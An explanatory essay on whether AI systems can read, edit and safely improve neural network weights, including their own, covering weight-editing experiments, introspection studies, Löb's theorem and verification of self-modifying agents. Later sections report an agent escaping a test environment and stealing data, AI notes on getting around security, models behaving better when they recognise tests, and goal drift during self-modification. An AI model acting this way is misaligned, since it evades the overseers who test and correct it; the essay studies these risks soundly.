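In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a person could have done the same. Each input to these networks represents one labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "moving objects", in one square of the grid. Goedecke used three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights leaving each input and draw the results as a map. On the Breakout map, the agent appears as a line along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man map shows the maze.

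The size of the first layer supports Goedecke's point. The layer has 500 inputs, one for each combination of 100 squares and five kinds of thing. Connecting them to 32 neurons takes 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network. Almost every weight Astra read was therefore labeled with what it was connected to, unlike a weight in the middle of a language model.

The task does not need a frontier model either. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a model with 27 billion weights. The model recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking between 46 and 65 minutes per game. More capable models still seem better at this kind of work. Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, links to a walk-through by the developer Lex Toumbourou, who found Claude Fable 5.2 much better than Opus 5.5.

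Astra had similar help with the shape-drawing networks. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that their last layer connects each neuron directly to the pixels, so its weights already look much like pictures of the shape. Astra drew outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes.

The text models were a harder test because the researchers removed the layers that connect to actual letters. Astra used Python to compare what was left. It chose the right language from three candidates in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. It was much better at finding the attention heads that copy earlier text. Its picks matched the heads researchers had measured in all three models, with no false positives. Astra used a published method for this, but it identified the function of these heads without running the network.

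Astra could not identify a character trait from weights alone. Takehi and colleagues gave it pairs of Gemma 3 models with 270 million weights each and asked which model in each pair was sycophantic. It failed in all four attempts. They then let it choose up to 16 texts and see each model's attention patterns on them, meaning which tokens each head attended to, but not the models' answers. With this information, Astra picked the right model in all three pairs it was given, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. This is thin evidence that seeing the network run helped, but it fits the other results. Copying has a recognisable form in the weights of an attention head, whereas nobody knows what form sycophancy should have.

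### Repairing and writing small networks

The car controller is the clearest case of foresight in the set. In a simulated physics game, a car had to back up before it could jump a ramp, and a trained controller failed all 256 attempts. Astra read the controller's weights and a recording of one failure, then changed about 6,000 weights (3.5%) in a single reply, without testing any changes. The edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

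This was one edit to one controller, and the tests measured only the task the edit was meant to fix. They don't show whether Astra knew what else would change. Still, Astra had to find a useful change to weights produced by training, and it had only one attempt.

Writing a network from scratch is a different skill. Astra wrote networks for three small Atari-style games in one reply each, without playing the games. Its Breakout network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games, compared with 25 for a PPO network trained for 500 million steps. Astra's networks scored slightly lower than PPO at Asterix (53 to 55) and much lower at Seaquest (53 to 89).

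Maier explains that Astra first designed an ordinary program, then translated it into weights. For Breakout, the program works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Astra knew what the weights did because it had chosen each one for a purpose, which doesn't require understanding weights that nobody chose. Maier also notes that the researchers never ran the same rules as ordinary code for comparison.

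Astra knew the purpose of every weight in the Go networks it wrote in Python for a 9-by-9 board, but trial runs still helped a great deal. Without running its networks, it produced one that won 54% to 55% of its games against each of two small PPO networks. With 50 batches of trial runs, it produced one that won 81% to 84%. Against a larger PPO network, which was the same size as Astra's and had trained on 20.5 million games, the networks written without trial runs won 26% to 43% of games, and those written with them won 70% to 79%.

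Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, applied the idea to a language model. An AI system wrote a program that turned statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into large tables, which make up over 97% of what the finished model stores. Ordinary training then produced a network of 103 million weights that reads the tables. The model's perplexity was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with the same number of trained weights but no tables.

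Kim also added a separate layer for new facts. After 10,000 facts were added, the model correctly answered 99.9% of questions about them and gave the same answers as before to 98.2% of unrelated questions. That is far better than the fact-editing methods that change trained weights. But the design avoids their problem rather than solving it, because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

### How Astra stopped a model from looping

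Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that can "think" in text before it answers. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space, and its developers warn about this in its documentation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at maths without using gradients. Astra went about it as follows:

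1. It read the model's answers to practice problems and saw that looping was the main fault. In its first practice run, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit.
2. It wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and ran the model on them. The average difference between the activations gave a direction *d* that goes with looping.
3. It looked for parts of the network that write this direction into the activations, and chose the feedforward parts of layers 15 and 19.
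4. It subtracted multiples of *d* from 131,072 of the weights with which those two layers write their output. That is 0.016% of the model.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt named looping as a possible issue but did not include a fix. Astra's diagnosis in the first step was therefore less independent than it looks.

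The subtraction is simple to write down. Suppose neuron *i* in one of these layers has activation *aᵢ* and writes *aᵢwᵢ* into the activations that the next layers read, where *wᵢ* is a list of 1,024 weights. The edit replaces *wᵢ* with *wᵢ* − *vᵢd* for some chosen amount *vᵢ*. The layer's output then changes by

−(*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + …) *d*

For an example with two numbers instead of 1,024, let *d* be (0, 1) and let a neuron write (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.8*d* leaves (0.6, 0), so the neuron no longer contributes to looping. Subtracting 1.0*d* leaves (0.6, −0.2), so the neuron now pushes against looping. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that Astra's edit went as far as the second case, so what the two layers add while the model is looping now points the opposite way.

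Wang and colleagues conclude from the same formula that editing the weights this way has the same effect as activation steering, an established technique that adds a multiple of a fixed direction to a network's activations. They therefore see Astra as a clever researcher applying a known method, and they credit it with one good choice, calculating *d* from short invented texts. Directions calculated from Qwen's real answers worked substantially worse.

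Goedecke would have tried much the same steps, and calls them "exactly what a competent human researcher could have and would have done". That seems right about the method, but a system trying to improve itself would still gain a great deal from a competent researcher it could copy thousands of times.

### What the trials contributed

Takehi and colleagues repeated the Qwen task with different numbers of batches, and each batch could contain hundreds of problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

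| Batches allowed | MATH-500 | Answers that reached the limit | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

With 10 or even 25 batches, Astra's edits hardly changed how often the model looped on maths problems. If Astra could have predicted which edit would stop the loops, 10 batches should have been enough to confirm it. This evidence is limited because Astra made only one attempt at each batch limit. On IFEval it did worse with 25 batches than with 10, so luck played a part.

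*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the successful attempt took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours that Astra spent waiting for a service to come back. By Barry's account, choosing which weights to change and by how much took about eight hours and 28 batches.

Barry replaced that part of the search with a linear program, which can find the best amounts *vᵢ* because the goal and the limits are all sums of those amounts with fixed multipliers. Two such calculations, each taking about a minute, produced an edit that scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same comparison. Barry's edit changed about 16,290 weights instead of roughly 130,000. It used the layers and the direction that Astra had found. With a direction Barry worked out himself, the score was 47.8%.

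Astra spent more than half of its allowed batches on something that can be calculated in minutes with ordinary mathematics. A more capable system would presumably notice this and do the calculation. But Barry started from a published account of what was wrong with the model and roughly where, and nobody has a formula for finding that.

### Whether the edited model was better

An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face confirmed the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% by rebuilding the edited model from the published logs and running the evaluation again. The rise comes mostly from stopping the loops. The share of answers that reached the limit fell by 60 percentage points and the share of correct answers rose by 40, so roughly two in three of the answers that the edit allowed to finish were right. Takehi and colleagues write that stopping the loops lets the model finish answers it could already work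 out, but does not make it better at maths.

A much easier way to stop them was to leave thinking mode off, which is the default for Qwen3.5-0.8B. A user of the researchers' code archive first repeated their test of the unedited model and got almost the same result, 7.2%. The user then switched thinking off and kept the same token limit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model then scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers are counted, and that only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit.

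The researchers replied that they had chosen a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that switching thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights. This is a fair defence of the experiment, which was about repairing a fault, but not of the headlines that called the model six times better at maths.

Jonathan Coletti repeated the comparison and found that the edit slightly lowered the model's scores when thinking mode was off. The drop on MATH-500 was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.3. The model also lost 1.4 points on a test of school maths problems and 1.7 on IFEval. With thinking on, the edited model scored 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 45.8% for the unedited model with thinking off. The edit may therefore have slightly improved the model's best performance, though with much longer answers.

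For a self-modifying system, the small losses matter more than the argument about headlines. Astra's edit changed one weight in 6,000, had a clear purpose, and helped on tests Astra had not been asked to improve. But it also did slight damage in a mode where the fault rarely occurs.

The same approach failed on Gemma 3, which rarely loops. Astra's best edit moved Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain Astra reported as "not established". Takehi and colleagues conclude that such an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an ability but could not add an ability the model lacked. A system trying to become more intelligent by editing its own weights would also need to add abilities it lacks.

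### A model that works on itself

Astra is a much stronger model than the ones it edited. Fan and colleagues removed this advantage by having Qwen3.5-27B edit itself, giving it Python, access to its activations and 20 batches of trial runs. In the session they describe in most detail, the model began with the same kind of fault. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were right.

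The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. The difference was clearest late in the network, so it removed the direction of that difference from late layers, but this made results worse in its tests. After eight batches, it wrote that every edit so far had done harm. It then removed 5% of the direction at layer 8 of 64, where the difference was small. All three tests of this edit showed an improvement. On 490 new problems with a longer limit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

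The model's first guess was to edit where the difference is largest. This was sensible but wrong, and the model could correct its mistake only by running edited copies. Researchers found a similar problem with causal tracing, which often shows where a fact seems to be stored but not where to edit it.

Its most successful edit, from a later session, was even simpler. It added 0.5 to one constant, the time-step bias, in all the layers that use a form of attention that takes less compute. Accuracy on the new problems rose to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space.

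Smaller models in the same family could not do any of this. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect any loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model's advantage seems to have been good experimental practice, though the comparison is rough because there was only about one session of each kind per model size.

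Fan and colleagues also gave the 27-billion-parameter model a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one table of weights, in layer 30, with very large random numbers, and the copy answered nothing correctly. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. After several wrong guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each table with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and no more than about 162 in any other. The model then reduced the extreme values in that table and in 19 others.

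The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, the copy solved 55.0%. The other 19 changes therefore lowered the score by 22 percentage points. The model had located the fault correctly, but it compared only the whole repair with no repair, so it did not detect the harm from the other changes.

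### Whether a system knows itself better than an outsider does

In these sessions, the model examined itself with tools it could have used on any other network. The editor and the subject were always the same model, so the results can't show whether studying itself gave the model an advantage. It could, if a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

Felix Binder and colleagues looked for such access in 2024. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as what the third letter of their answer would be if someone asked them for the next country in a list. They trained one model to answer such questions about itself, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to answer the same questions about the first. A Llama model with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o,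 which was generally more capable, predicted the Llama model's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on harder questions, such as ones about a story the model would write. Binder and colleagues suggested that the models might work out what they would say and then report a property of that answer. If so, a model predicts its behaviour by running itself rather than by using an explanation of how it works. Its predictions would change with its weights only because it uses those weights to make them.

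Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a more direct kind of access in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer. The model normally called the word an accident, but when he also added the word's concept to its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. The model used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word, but could not tell that someone had altered them.

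Later results are mixed. In December 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% success rate from a Llama model with only 8 billion weights, but the rate dropped sharply when they asked in slightly different ways. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing correctly among four options up to 70% of the time. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) found that a small trained addition to the activations made models detect far more of the injected concepts, so the low rates may partly reflect what models report by default rather than what they could report.

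Studies have also reached different results on whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched a similar model's. In the same year, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what features stand for and which activations affect an answer. A model usually learned to describe itself better than a different model learned to describe it, even when the other model was more capable. The natural language autoencoder also starts from copies of the model under study, so it may have the same advantage.

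This kind of self-access seems real but narrow. It concerns activations and behaviour, and none of these experiments asked a model about its weights.

### How far this is from forecasting edits to oneself

The number of weights is not the main obstacle. In Willison's Pac-Man test, the 27-billion-parameter model wrote 43,506 tokens of reasoning about 17,253 weights, or about 2.5 tokens per weight. At that rate, reading a network of a trillion weights would take 2.5 trillion tokens. Many copies of a trillion-weight system, working in parallel, could produce those tokens in about 14 hours on a data centre that does 10^20 useful operations per second.

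But it took all that reasoning to recognise a game from a network whose weights were nearly all labelled, and most of a language model's weights connect one unlabelled activation to another. Astra's performance already drops between small networks and large ones. It repaired a controller of 172,000 weights without any trials, but needed dozens of batches for one fault in a model of 800 million.

Astra and Qwen also could not use gradients, which the researchers blocked in both sets of experiments. A self-modifying system would not have this restriction. Gradients would have given simultaneous first-order estimates of the effect of changing each weight, and might have reduced the number of trials needed to choose edits. They would not have identified looping as the problem or shown whether an edit would do harm in a mode the system had not tested.

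In a direct test of self-knowledge, a model would receive a list of proposed edits to its own weights and predict, before any were tried, how each would affect a wide range of abilities. Researchers could then compare its predictions with first-order estimates and with the predictions of another model given the same tools. Takehi et al. and Fan et al. scored edits by their results, so an edit that worked by luck counted as much as one the model had understood.

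## How an agent could change itself without predicting everything

A model that could predict the effects of most edits to its weights still couldn't predict everything about an edit that made it more intelligent. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nobody could have predicted all its moves, because anyone who could would have been able to play the same moves and be at least as strong. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that, when perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one.

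Deep Blue's programmers ran it without being able to predict its exact moves. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how it searched through possible moves, and could conclude that it was "trying to win" whatever it played. An agent that approves a more capable successor likewise has to rely on what it knows about the successor's design, because it can't predict all of the successor's actions.

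Given enough time, a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, as a commenter on Arbital's page objects, but that amounts to running the program. The principle limits what an agent can predict without running a program, so the agent can still test a changed version of itself by running it. The principle also doesn't apply to every useful edit. An agent can predict all the outputs of a version that computes exactly the same answers in half the time.

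The standard theory of rational choice is poorly suited to agents that change themselves, because it scores a plan by working through everything that would follow, including every later decision. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this criticism in a report on self-improving agents, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They turned to formal proof, which can establish that every action of a successor has some property without listing the actions. They doubted that real agents would rely on proof alone, but thought it was the best formal model available.

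### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that relies on proof alone to decide whether to change itself. It starts with a problem-solving program, which may perform poorly, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its starting code.

The searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine and a proof that running this program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

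Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that changing now is better than waiting, because if it waited it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine accepts is the best available to it, given its axioms and resources.

However, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. It would have rejected Astra's repair of the looping Qwen model, which was supported only by test results. People routinely adopt improvements on such evidence, which weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the restriction should not worry anyone because, if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". More than 20 years after Schmidhuber's proposal, Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that the approach remains extremely difficult in practice because the proofs are hard to construct.

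### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proof system

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty, which would remain even if proofs took little computation. They describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent doesn't fully trust this component, so it follows a suggestion only if a proof in some proof system *T* shows that the action is at least as good as the fallback.

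Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor that works the same way and uses the same *T*. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its fallback action or an action for which it has a proof in *T*.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its fallback.

The agent needs the second step because, by Vinge's principle, it doesn't know which proofs the successor will find. But it has to establish that step inside *T*, and Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents this. The theorem holds for any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* already proves φ.

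Let φ be "burning down the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing". If *T* could establish step 2, it would prove φ and the same statement about every other action, so it would be useless as a check.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence, which logicians construct much as programmers construct a quine. Let *S* be the sentence "if *T* proves *S*, then φ", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ".

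1. If *T* proves *S*, then *T* can also confirm that it proves *S*. Combining the two gives a proof of φ.
2. *T* can follow that argument itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves φ".
3. Together with the supposition, this gives a proof of "if *T* proves *S*, then φ", which is *S*.
4. So *T* does prove *S*, and by the first step it proves φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted agents that would approve building similar agents, which would in turn approve building others like themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent facing this obstacle can't approve building even an exact copy of itself.

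Giving the agent more trust in its future self causes a different failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting longer is fine, so the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. At the next step it is in the same situation and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its future self can't reason this way, so it presses the button.

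Gödel machines also run into the obstacle. Such a machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, but it can't prove that its present proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it might approve the best possible policy by luck. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite would do better.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

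The simplest way for an agent to change itself without predicting everything is to use a series of proof systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts at level seven can build a successor that uses level six, and so on down. After seven rewrites, no lower system is left, so the agent can't build another successor this way.

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the next, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Each system trusts the next only on claims that some finite check would expose if they were false, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". This excludes "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait could refute it. Many goals fit the restriction if the agent gives later rewards steadily less weight.

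The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* replies that the problem is artificial. It argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs already believes, outside the proof system, that the system is sound, and can extend that belief to other agents' proofs. Mathematicians do treat each other's work this way. However, the procrastination argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor enough, whatever the source of that trust, so the post still needs an explanation of why its agent would press the button.

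An agent could also reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. On the assumption that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95%, even if it now thinks the statement improbable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that such a reasoner doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction.

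Because of the diagonal argument, a reasoner can't fully trust its future self's exact probabilities, only close approximations of them. An example is the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learns that its future self will give the sentence exactly 50%, it judges the sentence false. If it learns only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, it answers roughly 50%.

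This is trust in one's own beliefs after more thought, but an edited network might not think in the same way at all. This trust also doesn't yet tell an agent how to act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to address this second problem by looking for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. In the paper's most realistic result, the agent doesn't know its future actions, but it must judge their value as accurately as if it did. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The result also allows each self-modification to fix only one future response. Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches, and the results don't cover the agent this section started with, which wants to change itself to become smarter.

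### Proofs built from an explanation of the weights

An agent avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem if it proves something directly about its successor's weights, because it doesn't depend on proofs the successor will find later. Verifying a network can be extremely hard in the worst case, but an explanation of how the network works can make the proof much shorter.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using single-layer transformers with about 8,300 weights. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 16.8 million possible inputs, and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average, and found the same method in all of them. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it,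 then copies whichever number it attended to most.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every input. A shorter one uses the network's structure to reduce the number of cases to check. For instance, to show that the network handles the input 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof only has to show that it handles inputs ending in 12 whose other numbers are 40s and 5s, and those whose other numbers are 40s and 9s. This leaves far fewer cases. Even shorter proofs use the full explanation of how the network works and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always harms the network's performance as much as possible.

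| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because the worst cases of different parts don't always happen at the same time. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same quantity. When the quantity is 0, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is 1, they are 10 and 0, so the score is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The refinement in the table doubled the guarantee by grouping the parts that vary together before taking worst cases.

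This kind of proof is well suited to weight edits. The mathematical argument holds for any weights in a network of the same design, and only the final calculation uses the specific weights. After an edit, an agent could repeat that calculation without running the edited network on any input. An edit that broke the mechanism would lower the guaranteed accuracy, perhaps to zero, but the new guarantee would still be true.

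Gross and colleagues expect small unexplained errors to be the main obstacle in bigger networks. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 each, with random signs, typically add up to about 1. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that total unless it includes a reason why the signs differ. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, the approach the Alignment Research Center took.

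Progress since then has been modest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the method to networks that do modular addition and similar operations, but must still write the proofs by hand. The later proofs confirmed that a more detailed explanation gives a stronger guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention mechanisms in artificial transformers of up to four layers behave near a given input.

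Other work uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) has Lean-checked bounds on the error from compressing individual tables of weights. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses the risk that a proof describes an idealised network whose arithmetic differs from what the computer runs. None of this comes close to guaranteeing the overall behaviour of a language model.

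### Testing a copy and keeping the original

Self-improving systems in use today rely on tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps an archive of agents that have modified their own code and selects among them by benchmark score. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, warns that higher scores don't establish that an agent is safe, or better at anything outside the benchmark.

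Yang proposes a more careful procedure but has not built it. The agent may suggest changes to itself, but a separate evaluator tests them on hidden tasks and decides whether to accept them. A change must raise performance by a set amount and pass a safety threshold. The agent has no write access to the evaluator, the logs, the shutdown mechanism or the controls that restore the last good version. A cautious agent could also give the edited copy a small share of its work at first, and more only if nothing goes wrong.

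Old weights are easy to restore from an exact copy on disk, but the effects of an agent's actions may not be easy to undo. Schlak describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which an agent escaped a test environment, broke into another AI company's system and stole data, and nobody noticed for several days. Schlak also cites a Reuters report that an AI at OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around security measures. Restoring earlier weights does not reverse a theft or remove a note that the earlier version can read.

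Testing also wrongly passes more edits as the number of candidates grows. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 edits, of which one is a real improvement, and its test wrongly passes 1% of the rest. It will accept about 11 edits, and ten of them will be useless or worse. It can retest those 11 on fresh problems, but it will still miss failures as rare as one in a billion unless it runs billions of trials.

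An agent's goals can change too slowly for any single test to detect. If the agent compares each version only with the one before and accepts a drop of 0.1 points on some measure of honesty, a hundred edits can lower the score by ten points. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, as long as the measure still works. But a smarter successor should answer some questions differently, and the original may be unable to tell whether those differences come from better judgement or different values. This is another example of Vinge's principle.

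Even a small risk of altering an agent's goals adds up over many changes. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* makes this argument with a story about an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs a successor to run on faster hardware. If each change independently has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, they survive a hundred changes only 37% of the time. To have a 99% chance of preserving them through a thousand changes, the AI would need to keep the risk of each one to about one in 100,000. In the story, the AI devises a two-day test for its successor. It then discovers that rivals who care much less about preserving their goals are experimenting recklessly with their own successors, so it cuts the test to under two hours to keep up.

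The judge may also share the faults of what it judges. Two judges that each miss 10% of bad edits will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies of one network with the same blind spots. An edited system that grades itself is even less reliable, because the edit may have changed its standards along with its behaviour. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, have behaved better when they recognised a test, so a successor could pass without having the goals the test was meant to confirm.

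Another researcher, Zitong Yang, told Schlak that verification is the main obstacle to autonomous self-improvement. An agent that can't tell whether its latest change was good may not get past the first round of changes.

### Moving work out of the weights

Astra built game-playing networks by designing a program and translating it into weights. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes the reverse, in which an AI rewrites its own network as code and can then improve the code without an expensive training run. Ordinary code can do the clock network's job in a few instructions, which makes the idea plausible.

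The post compares training to evolution, which never produced steel bones because no series of small, useful steps leads to them. An engineer can choose steel directly. If intelligence is like this, a designed mind could go well beyond a trained one, and might do so quickly. The network's safety training might not carry over to the designed mind. The post therefore recommends that laboratories stop AI systems from studying their own weights. One commenter doubted that this would be enough, since an AI with access to other hardware could train a twin and study that.

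The post's shakiest assumption, by its own account, is that the extracted code would run efficiently even though current chips are so well suited to neural networks. Another commenter thought arithmetic was the wrong example. The procedure for searching through possible plans is easy to write as short code, but it works well only with good estimates of which plans are promising. Those estimates come from large networks that may not reduce to anything simpler. The commenter also thought that code would lose a network's ability to keep learning. The post's author answered that the AI would need to replace only some parts.

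This objection is strong against a complete translation into code but weaker against a partial one. Much of the argument was also about speed, but slower code could still be worth having if the agent could predict the effects of changing it.

Such predictions are easier for code because it is divided into functions, and programmers can specify exactly what each one must do. A sorting function, for example, must return the same items in order. Once a proof shows that a function meets its specification, other proofs can rely on the specification without referring to the function's code. Someone who rewrites the function has to prove only that the new version meets the specification too. The layers of a trained network have no such specifications, so after editing one, an agent may have to check everything downstream again.

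An agent could get some of this benefit by giving its network a verified calculator. The proof would show that the calculator computes correctly, but not that the network sends it the right problems or copies the answers correctly. The agent could leave its old arithmetic circuit in place and so avoid the side effects of a weight edit.

An agent could also choose a successor whose network is easier to read. One commenter on *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* expected sparser networks to be faster and easier to verify, and another suggested not building messy ones. The essay's author replied that readability comes in degrees, and that achieving it might take a share of an agent's resources for a very long time. An agent with reckless rivals might not be able to spare those resources.

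### Competence and goals

| Method | What it can guarantee about competence | What it can guarantee about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the weights | A minimum accuracy over all inputs, so far only in toy networks | Nothing until someone can define the goals precisely and find them in the network |
| Trial and reversion | A measured score with a margin of error, for inputs like those in the test | Good behaviour in the situations tested, if the system didn't recognise them as tests |
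| Moving functions into code | Exact properties of the functions moved | Limits on any action that has to pass through the code |

All three methods work better for competence, because an agent can usually say what a right answer is. A gate written in code, such as a filter on commands to delete files, can still restrict a system whose goals nobody understands. But the filter gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it or delete the files another way.

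An agent whose goals were written as code could still change what it pursues by editing other parts of itself, even if it never touched that code. Suppose the goal is a formula that subtracts a point whenever someone gets hurt. The agent still needs a neural network to recognise when someone is hurt, because no one knows how to write that part as a short program. An edit that makes the network slightly worse at detecting injuries changes what the agent pursues, even though the formula stays the same. To keep its goals, the agent would have to confirm after every edit that the network still recognises the same things, including in situations that neither the old nor the new version has encountered.
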